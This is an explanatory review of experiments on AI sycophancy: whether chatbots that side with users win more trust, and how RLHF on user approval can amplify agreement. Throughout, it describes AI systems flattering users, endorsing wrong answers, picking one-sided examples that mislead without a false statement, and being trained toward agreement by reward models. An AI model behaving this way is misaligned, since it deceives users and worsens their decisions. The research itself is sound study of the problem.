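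In the live experiment, the approving assistant scored about 5.7 for performance trust and the condemning one about 5.3. Without a score for a balanced assistant, the experiment can't show how much of that gap arose because approval raised trust and how much because condemnation lowered it.

Ordinary assistants already side with users about as often as the approving assistant did. If approval increases users' trust, making ordinary assistants more balanced will reduce it. But if users only lose trust when an assistant condemns them, developers could make assistants balanced without lowering their trust ratings.

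Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. This suggests that a balanced assistant might score closer to the approving one, though nobody in these experiments rated a balanced assistant. If it did, much of the gap would come from people giving lower ratings to the condemning assistant.

The imagined quarrels have a verdict, but they raise another problem. If we accept the forum's view as correct, every approving reply was wrong and agreed with the poster, while every disapproving reply was right and disagreed. In the regression model from the first section, the gap in trust is then

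$$(b_0 + b_2) - (b_0 + b_1) = b_2 - b_1$$

which is the agreement effect among wrong answers minus the correctness effect among answers that disagree. A positive gap shows only that the agreement effect was larger. Participants also never gave their own view of the quarrel beforehand. Someone who privately thought the poster had been insensitive would have disagreed with the "agreeable" reply.

Strangers on a forum may not be the right standard. The user's friends might have been more forgiving, or might have worried more about the consequences of encouraging her. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, an exchange of letters in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect. They chose people with no stake in the quarrel because users often see AI as a neutral outsider, and they got similar results when online workers judged the posts.

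### Agreement compared with balance

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, compared an assistant that took the user's side with a balanced one. They had 224 US adults chat about driverless cars with a version of GPT-4o for about six minutes. The assistant always began with a neutral overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then either gave only arguments that supported this opinion or continued to present both sides. Sun and Wang also varied its tone, which was either complimentary ("That's an excellent point!") or neutral and professional.

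They conclude that agreement raised trust when the tone was neutral and lowered it when the tone was complimentary. Their explanation is perceived authenticity. A user may accept agreement on its own as sincere, but when agreement and compliments come together, she starts to suspect that the assistant is just trying to please her. Participants rated authenticity from 1 to 7 by saying how far they disagreed with three statements, for example that the assistant was "pretending something just to please its users":

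| Tone | Adapted to the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |

Agreement raised authenticity by 0.38 points when the tone was neutral and lowered it by 0.48 points when the tone was complimentary. The difference between these two effects was significant (p = .033), but judging by the standard errors, neither effect would be significant by itself.

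The result for trust is less direct. Sun and Wang report no test of whether agreement and tone jointly changed the trust ratings themselves. Instead they used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate variable:

$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b$$

Here $a$ is the effect of agreement on authenticity, and $b$ is how much trust rises with each point of authenticity. For cognitive trust, which covers qualities such as being reliable and informed, they found that the indirect effect was 0.16 points lower with the complimentary tone than with the neutral one. Since $a$ differed by 0.86 points between the tones, $b$ must be about 0.19. Agreement would therefore have raised cognitive trust through authenticity by about 0.07 points with the neutral tone and lowered it by about 0.09 with the complimentary one. Both effects are very small on a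 7-point scale.

Agreement also raised trust by making participants less resistant. They were less irritated by the assistant that adapted to their opinion and looked for fewer flaws in its messages. Psychologists call this resistance reactance and explain it as a response to feeling that someone is trying to restrict one's freedom to think or choose. Lower reactance raised cognitive trust by 0.25 points, nearly three times as much as agreement would have lowered it through authenticity when the tone was complimentary.

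These estimates come from separate analyses of overlapping reactions, so we can't add them up. But they don't rule out that people trusted the agreeable, complimentary assistant at least as much as the balanced, complimentary one. Compliments also made the assistant feel more like a social partner, which was associated with higher trust of every kind Sun and Wang measured.

Another weakness of the mediation analysis is that participants rated authenticity, reactance and trust in the same questionnaire, and Sun and Wang didn't vary authenticity separately. Someone who trusted the assistant for some other reason might have rated it as sincere as a result. The tones were also hard to tell apart. Participants rated how complimentary and friendly the assistant was at 4.97 with the complimentary tone and 4.81 with the neutral one, so the experiment may have understated the effect of heavy flattery.

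Still, as in the experiment with imagined quarrels, a friendlier manner improved ratings of the assistant that did not simply agree and worsened ratings of the one that did. This also fits the finding that people reading others' conversations trusted a chatbot less when it seemed to grovel. Each of these results is fairly weak alone, but together they suggest that people trust an assistant that agrees with them most when nothing else about it looks like an attempt to please.

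In their comments, 26 of the participants who got both agreement and compliments expressed scepticism. One compared the assistant to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously, and others complained that it added nothing to what they had said. One participant whose assistant used a neutral tone noticed the agreement but thought he had earned it, because "I was making good points".

### Political opinions

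Sun and Wang chose driverless cars partly because people's opinions on them are evenly divided. They note that the results may not carry over to more polarising subjects. People may care much more about having their political views confirmed, and an assistant that presents both sides may seem to be arguing for the opposing party.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average* describes a preprint by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. As the titles indicate, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and gave them a higher opinion of themselves. The second finding resembles the result from the quarrels, where approval made participants surer they had been in the right.

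Perceived bias could connect such changes to trust. A user convinced that a tax is unfair may think an assistant that agrees with her is stating facts and one that disagrees is taking sides. She would then rate the agreeable assistant as more honest, believing that she was rewarding neutrality. If the conversation also made her opinion more extreme, a balanced assistant would seem even more biased to her next time.

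### Why agreement might raise trust

The simplest explanation is that people enjoy validation. Cheng and colleagues note that people like to see themselves as good and generous. They also cite earlier studies in which people judged algorithms fairer and more trustworthy when the outcome favoured them. This would explain why the assistant's approval raised participants' intention to use it again by 13%, more than it raised either kind of trust. It would also explain the higher moral trust, since taking someone's side is more considerate than condemning them.

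Performance trust is harder to explain this way, because none of its items is about kindness. Yet it rose by almost exactly as much as moral trust in the live experiment. This may have been a halo effect, with participants rating the assistant as more competent because its approval pleased them.

Users may also infer competence from agreement. Suppose a user is 80% sure that she behaved well, and thinks the assistant is equally likely to be a good judge that is right 90% of the time or a poor one that is right 50% of the time. Before it replies, she expects it to be right 70% of the time. She should raise this estimate to about 74% if it sides with her and lower it to about 64% if it sides against her.

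In this example, disagreement lowers the user's trust more than agreement raises it, because the user expected agreement. The inference explanation therefore also suggests that part of the gap in the live experiment came from users trusting the assistant less when it condemned them. It predicts a larger gap among people who were surer beforehand that they were right, and no gap among those who had no idea who was right. Cheng and colleagues waited until after the conversation to ask participants how right they had been, so their data can't be used to test this.

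The inference also becomes circular if the assistant changes the belief that the user judges it by. A user who was 80% sure she was right in the quarrel may be 95% sure after eight rounds of approval. The assistant's agreement then looks to her like stronger evidence of its good judgement, although all she has learned is that it was on her side.

Users may also fail to notice sycophancy. This can't raise trust by itself, but it can stop users from discounting the assistant's approval. The main evidence in the quarrel experiments is that participants described both assistants as objective equally often. Stanford University's news report (2026) took this as a sign that users couldn't tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. The report suggests this was because models rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to phrase their support in neutral, academic language.

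This evidence is weaker than it sounds because nobody asked participants whether their assistant was objective. They wrote freely about their impressions after the live conversations, and a language model counted how many mentioned objectivity or a lack of bias. Only 7% did so for the approving assistant and 8% for the disapproving one. Those who called the approving assistant objective may also have been partly right, since some of them probably had behaved reasonably.

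Sun and Wang's participants noticed agreement to some extent. For changing its opinions to match theirs, they rated the assistant that adapted to their views 4.58 out of 7, against 4.01 for the balanced one. Dan Jurafsky, senior author on the quarrel experiments, also says users know that models flatter them but miss how the flattery affects them. A user can therefore know that assistants tend to flatter and still believe she deserved the approval this time.

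These explanations predict different results if researchers warn users in advance that an assistant will take their side whatever they say. Trust based on inference should disappear, because the assistant's approval would carry no information. Trust that depends on not noticing the bias should disappear too. Trust based on the pleasure of validation might survive, since people can enjoy a compliment even when they know it may be insincere. Cheng and colleagues suggest that users' preferences may shift once sycophancy becomes visible, but they told participants about the assistant's instructions only after collecting the ratings.

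## Does agreement still win trust when answers can be checked?

People can't look up who was right in a quarrel, but they can check the answer to a factual question, such as which month Napoleon died in. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) used factual questions and found that people trusted a sycophantic assistant less than an ordinary one.

One hundred people from the UK, the US, Australia and Canada each answered three questions. For each question, they gave a first answer and then a final one, with an assistant available in between. They had to use the assistant for the first question but could choose whether to use it for the other two. Half had ordinary ChatGPT, and the other half had a version that Carro had customised to agree with whatever they said.

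Carro counted participants as trusting the assistant if they consulted it and adopted its answer. Among people using ordinary ChatGPT, 47 of 50 (94%) did this on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 (58%) among those using the sycophantic version. Participants also filled in an eight-item trust questionnaire before and after the task. Trust fell on every item among users of the sycophantic version, though by no more than a point on a five-point scale, and it rose among users of ordinary ChatGPT.

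The 58% figure is hard to interpret because users usually end up with the same final answer whether they follow an assistant that always agrees or ignore it. Among the participants who never saw the correct answers, 16 followed the sycophantic assistant on all three questions, but 15 of those 16 described its responses as neither reliable nor accurate.

### How visible the errors were

The sycophancy in this experiment was easy to notice. Carro acknowledges that the assistant's agreement was highly exaggerated, and 12 of those 16 participants said they found the assistant unreliable because it tended to agree with them.

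Agreement is also more suspicious when the user is guessing. Suppose a user guesses at random that Napoleon died in March, and the assistant agrees. An assistant that always knows the answer would agree with a random month one time in twelve, while one that agrees with everything would agree every time. If she first thought there was a 5% chance that this assistant agrees with everything, she should now put it at 39%, and at 88% if it confirms a second random guess of a month. She can work this out without learning the right answer. In the quarrels, most people presumably thought they had a reasonable case, so they had less reason to be suspicious when the assistant agreed.

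Seeing the correct answers may also have mattered. Carro showed them to half of each group after each question. Among people with the sycophantic assistant, trust ratings fell significantly in the half that saw the answers (p = .0016) but not in the half that didn't (p = .26). This fits the feedback experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which an inaccurate advisor lost much more trust when people learned the correct answers. Carro still concludes that trust fell whether or not people could verify what the assistant had said. The evidence doesn't settle whether seeing the answers made a difference, because each half had only about 25 people and Carro didn't directly test the difference between them.

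Carro also excluded 70 of the original 170 participants, either because they hadn't followed the instructions or because the customised assistant had given them accurate answers instead of agreeable ones. The results therefore describe people whose assistant was consistently sycophantic.

When a participant's first guess was wrong, the sycophantic assistant gave a wrong answer that agreed with it, while ordinary ChatGPT presumably tended to give a correct answer that contradicted it. The agreement and correctness effects in the first section's regression model therefore worked in opposite directions, as they did in the imagined quarrels, but here correctness outweighed agreement.

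### An assistant that keeps its correct answers

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain of Duke University measured accuracy and user ratings in separate tasks. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The baseline had no special instructions. The objective persona had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, correct the user directly, and change its position only for a good reason. The soft-sycophantic persona began by affirming the user and raised any concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic persona never told users they were wrong and gave way whenever they objected.

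Naveed and Fain first ran these personas through published tests:

| Test result | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated the user in social situations | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Accuracy on general knowledge, no pressure | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Accuracy after repeated challenges | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |

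All four versions answered neutral questions equally well, but they differed greatly when a simulated user kept arguing for another answer, usually a wrong one. The hard-sycophantic persona gave up nearly all of its correct answers, and even the baseline ended with 60% right.

In the first user study, 200 US adults each discussed three policy proposals with one of the personas. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, participants rated on five-point scales how respectfully the assistant had treated their viewpoint, how much they had trusted its information and reasoning, and how satisfied they were with the conversation.

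The objective persona averaged 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the baseline, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with the baseline's 4.41. For respect, it averaged 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. The trust gap with the baseline was still about half a point after adjusting for participants' initial opinions and confidence, their familiarity with the topic, and the topic itself. The objective persona scored significantly lower than all three other personas for respect and satisfaction, but for trust it scored significantly lower only than the baseline. Neither sycophantic persona differed significantly from the baseline on any rating.

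The accuracy figures come from factual tests that these participants never saw, and the proposals they discussed have no correct answer, so they weren't rejecting correct answers. Naveed and Fain's "accuracy-approval gap" is therefore between an assistant's performance in one setting and its ratings in another. A developer who chose between the personas by their ratings would still pick the baseline over a version that kept many more of its correct answers.

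People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between personas. But they became less confident in 14% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 4% with the baseline. That may be a sign of useful advice, since good criticism should sometimes make people doubt their views. It could also help explain the lower ratings, because people may resent an assistant that leaves them less sure of themselves.

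In the second user study, 198 other people drafted two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They revised each draft with feedback from one of the personas. Users of the objective persona lengthened their drafts by 15 words on average, compared with 7 for users of the soft-sycophantic persona and 9 for the other two groups. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality when graded by an AI. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, as 64% of the participants described their English as advanced. Blunt and flattering feedback may be about equally useful for a simple complaint.

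### Disagreement or an unfriendly manner?

The objective persona's instructions changed its manner as well as its opinions. It was told to skip unnecessary praise, to be brief, and not to soften corrections so much that they became unclear. It was also told to be respectful, but people may still have found it cold. Naveed and Fain say they can't tell whether users disliked being contradicted or disliked how the assistant did it.

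On the study's test of agreement with opinions about language research, the objective persona agreed with the user 55% of the time, the baseline 72% and the hard-sycophantic persona 90%. The two increases were almost equal, at 17 and 18 percentage points, but trust ratings rose only from the objective persona to the baseline. If agreement steadily increased trust, both steps should have raised the ratings.

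Users may want only a certain amount of agreement. The baseline's ratings were also well above 4 out of 5, which left limited room for improvement. But we would expect the same pattern if manner was the main influence, because the baseline is already polite and encouraging. When a user said she really liked a piece of work, for example, the baseline judged it more favourably than before in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties, slightly more often than either sycophantic persona did.

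In the imagined quarrels, disapproval barely lowered trust in a friendly assistant, which supports the second explanation. A fifth persona, as warm as the baseline and as hard to sway as the objective one, would have tested this explanation directly.

### A flattering chatbot that ruined the work

A computer program can be checked in a way that an opinion about plastic bans can't. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty prediction models. One model predicted who had a high income, the other predicted wine quality, and each contained four planted errors. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes per model and used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other.

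Both chatbots were based on GPT-4.1. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, so that the sycophantic chatbot would have something to agree with. A separate language model, which had the solutions, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot. The highly sycophantic version was instructed to support these misconceptions. The other had no special instructions and usually corrected them.

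The researchers scored each repair from the model's F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the cases it is looking for and raises few false alarms:

$$\text{relative improvement} = \frac{F_{\text{student}} - F_{\text{start}}}{F_{\text{fixed}} - F_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $F_{\text{fixed}}$ is the score with all four errors repaired. Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot but only 5% with the highly sycophantic one, which was not significantly different from no improvement. They relied on both chatbots about equally often, but with the highly sycophantic one they spent much more of their time acting on bad advice.

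Yet the students gave the two chatbots similar ratings:

| Statement rated from 1 to 7 | Result |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is helpful | No significant difference |
| I can rely on the chatbot | No significant difference |
| I enjoyed using the chatbot | No significant difference |
| It made me more confident in my ideas | No significant difference |
| I learned skills for solving such problems | No significant difference |
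| It helped me consider alternative ideas | Higher with less sycophancy (p = .02) |
| The model was significantly improved | Higher with less sycophancy (p = .04) |
| I was cognitively engaged | Higher with less sycophancy (p = .04) |

The students could rerun the program and see its scores, and they had some sense that the repair had gone better with the less sycophantic chatbot. But this didn't clearly make them think that chatbot was more reliable. Some blamed themselves. One student thought the work with the sycophantic chatbot had gone badly because of their own uninformed questions, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because nobody had asked for any.

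Only seven of the 24 noticed a difference related to sycophancy. Five noticed a different change, such as the formatting, and twelve noticed none.

A correct answer can lower a user's trust in an assistant. One student believed that the income model couldn't be overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere) because it used only six pieces of information about each person. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that it was overfitting. The student ignored the correction and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability, still convinced that it had been wrong. The program's scores could have helped someone who knew how to read them settle the question.

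With 24 students, Bo and colleagues had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. They would probably have missed an effect on trust about half that size, like the one in the live quarrel experiment. The three significant differences are also tentative, because some of the eight comparisons could be significant by chance. The evidence for the gap in performance is much stronger (p = .003). We can conclude that students didn't penalise the sycophantic chatbot in proportion to the harm it did, but not that they trusted both chatbots equally.

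### Misleading people without saying anything false

An assistant can also mislead people by choosing which true things to show them, which leaves no false answer to catch. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studied this with a classic puzzle in which participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess that the numbers go up by two.

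Suppose a user thinks these two rules are equally likely and tells the chatbot that the numbers go up by two. It shows her 8-10-12. She assumes that it picks its examples at random from those that fit the true rule, and updates her belief in each possible rule $h$ accordingly:

$$p(h \mid d_0, d_1) \propto p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)$$

where $d_0$ is the original sequence and $d_1$ is the new one. If the numbers had to go up by two, every example would do so. If they only had to be even, perhaps one example in ten would. Her confidence in "up by two" should therefore rise from 50% to 91%, and to 99% after another such example.

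But a sycophantic chatbot chooses examples to fit what she said, so it would have shown her 8-10-12 under either rule, and she has learned nothing from it. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, belief in each rule is exactly the same after the conversation as before. Individual users still become surer of whichever rule they happened to name. This happens even to users who aren't vain or biased, because they are mistaken about how the chatbot chooses its examples.

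The researchers tested the idea on 557 people, who each went through three rounds with GPT-5.1. They varied how it chose its examples:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Discovered the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Examples that contradicted the user's guess | 14.1% |
| Enthusiastic agreement, no instructions on examples | 11.8% |
| Examples that fitted the user's guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |

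People were five times as likely to find the rule with random examples as with ordinary GPT-5.1. Ordinary GPT-5.1 also raised people's confidence about as much as a version instructed to be sycophantic. But in the most direct comparison, people shown examples that fitted their guess and people shown examples that contradicted it did not differ significantly in how often they found the rule (p = .14). The evidence that random examples help is therefore stronger than the evidence that confirming examples do more harm than contradicting ones.

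Batista and Griffiths report no trust ratings, but their dropout rates are weak evidence of how people felt. Of those who saw random sequences, 16% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot kept confirming, so the most useful version may have been the most frustrating. The dropouts also make the confidence comparisons less certain, because the people who left may have been the least sure of themselves.

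### When the advice is informative anyway

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with much more reassuring results. They recruited 1,510 US adults, who each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as estimating a taxpayer's bill, while others depended on the person's preferences, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Many had real money at stake.

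Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to no conversation, a conversation with a baseline chatbot, or a conversation with a chatbot also instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The conversations lasted about three minutes. The no-conversation condition shows what people would have decided without AI, which the quarrel experiments couldn't show.

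The baseline chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Yet talking to the baseline chatbot moved people away from their initial leaning. On a decision such as how much to send, those who had leaned towards a high number chose lower ones, and those who had leaned towards a low number chose higher ones. The change in the gap between the two groups, in standard deviations, was

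$$\Delta = \beta_{\text{high}} - \beta_{\text{low}} = -0.113 - 0.103 = -0.216$$

where each $\beta$ is the effect of the conversation on that group's decisions. This removed about a fifth of the original gap. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap barely changed (−0.03).

Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% wrongly predicted that the baseline chatbot would push people further in the direction they were already leaning.

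This likely happened because the chatbot's advice contained useful information as well as encouragement. Even if only four in ten considerations go against a user's leaning, those may be the ones they hadn't thought of. On questions with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. More sycophancy produced less movement, so the movement was not a backlash against flattery.

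After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been on five-point scales, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision. They didn't know which version they had, and the researchers honoured the choice for a random 1% of them. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half the newer GPT-5.2, so we can compare the effect of sycophancy with the effect of a better model:

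| Rating | More sycophantic instead of baseline | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyable | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |

People liked the more sycophantic chatbot less and were less inclined to want it again, but these differences were tiny, and the second was only marginally significant (p < .10). Still, with about 10,000 conversations, the experiment rules out any sizeable preference for extra sycophancy in decisions like these. Using the newer model improved ratings considerably more than reducing sycophancy did.

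Nobody in the experiment used an assistant with no sycophancy, so these results don't show that people would prefer one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that developers may already have set their models to about the level of sycophancy users like best. They sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models, and all 54 gave more supporting than opposing considerations.

The participants also didn't rate their trust. Usefulness is close to performance trust, but someone can find a conversation useful for the ideas it produced without believing everything in it. Moving people away from their initial leaning is clearly an improvement only when there is a correct answer. Someone who gives less to a stranger after talking to a chatbot hasn't necessarily made a better decision.

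Most of these decisions didn't involve the participant's self-image. Learning that you overestimated a tax bill is less painful than learning that you treated your brother badly. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions of identity or ego, and cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues as evidence.

### An experiment that varies correctness and agreement separately

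None of these studies separates the effect of correctness from the effect of agreement. In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) plan an experiment that would separate them. Their registration, from May 2026, contains no results.

They plan to recruit 800 US adults. Each will answer 30 multiple-choice questions and, after each one, see an AI answer, estimate how likely it is to be correct, and give it up to five stars. Some participants get English and maths questions, and others get questions about US social groups on which people often hold mistaken beliefs. The AI's answer depends on chance and on whether the participant was right:

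| Participant's answer | AI agrees | AI gives the correct answer instead | AI gives a different wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 75% | – | 25% |
| Wrong, high-agreement group | 45% | 44% | 11% |
| Wrong, low-agreement group | 25% | 47% | 28% |

The last column solves the problem with two-option questions. When a participant is wrong, the difference between her ratings of wrong answers that agree with her and wrong answers that disagree is the agreement effect. The difference between her ratings of correct and wrong answers that both disagree with her is the correctness effect. Neither comparison depends on whether she knew the answer, because she was wrong in every case. The two groups also get answers that are almost equally accurate but agree with them at very different rates.

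Caprini and colleagues will attach explanations from ten prepared templates, so that correct or agreeable answers aren't better worded than others. Participants will have reason to be honest because they will earn bonuses for accuracy and know that their ratings will affect the kind of answers an AI gives them.

Half of the participants will see the correct answer before they rate the AI's answer, and the other half will see it afterwards. This could distinguish two explanations for why agreement raises trust. If people reward agreement only because they take it as a sign that the AI is right, the effect should disappear once they know the correct answer. If they enjoy having the AI share their mistakes, the effect should persist. The researchers mention that the smallest effect in a pilot study was 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large, but they don't give its direction.

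The star ratings will measure which answers people want, which isn't quite the same as trust. The estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct are closer to trust, and researchers can compare them directly with the answers' actual accuracy.

A separate, ongoing project at MIT might help answer the question about manner. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes how Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo distinguish two kinds of sycophancy: shifting an answer towards the user's belief, and flattering and reassuring the user. They plan to vary both in the AI's answers and study how this affects people's decisions.

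### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once, and some of these differences explain the results better than others:

| Task | Could users see the errors? | Alternative to the more sycophantic assistant | Ratings of the more sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three factual questions | Easily, and half saw the answers | Ordinary ChatGPT | Lower trust |
| Policy discussions, hard-sycophantic persona | No correct answer | Ordinary model | No significant difference in trust |
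| Policy discussions, baseline persona | No correct answer | Direct, critical version | Higher trust |
| Repairing prediction models | Only with some expertise | Version that corrected misconceptions | No significant difference in reliability |
| Thirty economic decisions | Sometimes, with effort | Ordinary, mildly sycophantic model | Slightly less useful |
| Participants' own quarrels | No independent verdict | Version that condemned the user | Higher trust |

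Whether the more agreeable assistant gets higher ratings seems to depend mostly on what it is compared with. Making an ordinary assistant more sycophantic didn't raise its ratings in any of these experiments. The more agreeable assistant was rated higher only when the other one had been told to criticise or condemn. The students' less sycophantic chatbot also contradicted people, but it hadn't been told to be blunt, and it lost no detectable trust. This suggests that people mark down harsh disagreement more than they reward extra agreement, although the evidence comes from comparing separate studies with different tasks.

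Visible errors probably explain why trust fell so clearly in Carro's experiment, while other participants hardly noticed a difference. The kind of sycophancy also differed. Carro's assistant openly endorsed wrong answers, while the more sycophantic chatbot in the economic decisions mainly offered a more one-sided selection of arguments. Ye and colleagues found that researchers use the same word for both. Users can catch a wrong answer by looking up one fact, but to catch a one-sided selection they have to notice which arguments are missing.

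The effect of stakes is harder to judge. People could lose money in the economic decisions and some self-respect in the quarrels, while the students and Carro's participants had little to lose from a wrong answer. Higher stakes could push trust in either direction, because people have reason to want the truth when their money is at risk and approval when their self-respect is. None of these researchers varied the stakes within a single task.

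How large the problem looks also depends on which outcome researchers measure, as it did in the quarrels. In the economic decisions, the more sycophantic chatbot made people surer of their choices than the baseline did, but it seemed to improve their accuracy less, and they found it slightly less useful. A developer who saw flat or falling ratings could therefore conclude that users were resisting the flattery when they were becoming more certain of their mistakes.

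## What happens when user approval is used to train assistants?

Developers use people's judgements to train assistants as well as to compare them. If people even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, training on their judgements could make the next version of an assistant much more agreeable.

### Ratings, thumbs and choices

Developers usually train assistants on signals simpler than trust ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a choice between two answers to the same request.

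A developer can learn from a thumbs-up that a user was satisfied at that moment, but not why. She may have pressed it because the answer was correct, saved her an hour, or said she was right. The developer also can't tell how she would have rated a different answer, and gets no data from users who never rate answers. This feedback is attractive because of its price. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that developers get it from users for free but have to pay annotators.

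A choice between two answers is better evidence about the answers than a trust rating is, because the same person judges both and it doesn't matter whether she is generally trusting or suspicious. But she has to pick one even if both are wrong, and she may pick the friendlier answer while trusting both equally. The chooser is also often a paid annotator who didn't ask the question and has no opinion of her own at stake.

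None of these signals can stand in for accuracy when the person giving them can't check the answer.

### From choices to behaviour

Developers usually train on such choices with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit.

First, people compare pairs of answers. The developer then fits a reward model (also called a preference model), which gives each answer a score $r$, so that the differences in score predict people's choices. In the common Bradley-Terry version, the probability that people choose answer 1 over answer 0 is

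$$P(1 \succ 0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_0)}}$$

Suppose a user says something false, and one answer agrees with her while another corrects her. If annotators choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, its score has to be higher than the correcting answer's by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the new probability of each answer $y$ is

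$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation. If every agreeing answer scores 0.2 more than every correction, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.2\beta}$. For an assistant that originally agreed with 20% of false statements, this gives:

| Strength of optimisation ($\beta$) | Agreement, if annotators choose agreement 55% of the time | Agreement, if they choose correction 55% of the time |
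|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | 0.4% |

The annotators are nearly indifferent in both columns, but strong optimisation produces an assistant that agrees almost always or almost never. The result also depends on how often the assistant agreed before optimisation. One that agreed with only one false statement in 1,000 would still agree with fewer than one in 100 at an optimisation strength of 10.

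Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor agreeing with users over correcting them. They used factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer. For each prompt, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts as the number of answers grew, and less common on the others.

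These reward models gave corrections higher scores in most cases, so training on them should reduce sycophancy in those cases. But in the other 30–40%, training makes the assistant more likely to confirm the user's mistake.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false statement. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the annotators' bias and return agreement to 20%, but no lower. They derive this correction mathematically but don't train an assistant with it. The correction requires a program that detects when an answer agrees with the user, which is difficult when the user only hints at an opinion.

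They also suspect that the bias is worse when users judge answers to their own questions, because a user who holds a mistaken belief will tend to favour the answer that shares it. Independent annotators are less likely to have the same misconception. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason to be more careful with thumbs-ups from users than with annotators' choices. But annotators can share biases too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions may bias them in the same direction, in which case checking that they agree won't remove the bias.

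### What people's choices rewarded

The best-known early evidence on real choices comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had used for training. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, friendly or concise they were, and then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices.

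Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer was chosen, though not always the best. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so the 55% in the example above is roughly realistic.

The researchers then wrote replies to 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For the replies that agreed with the user, they picked the most convincing of 4,096 drafts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me") 95% of the time, probably in large part because the bare correction offers so little. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher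 45% of the time.

Crowd workers also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers couldn't look anything up and, as far as anyone knew, didn't hold the misconceptions themselves. Their mistakes therefore suggest that they found the wrong answers convincing, not that they enjoyed being agreed with.

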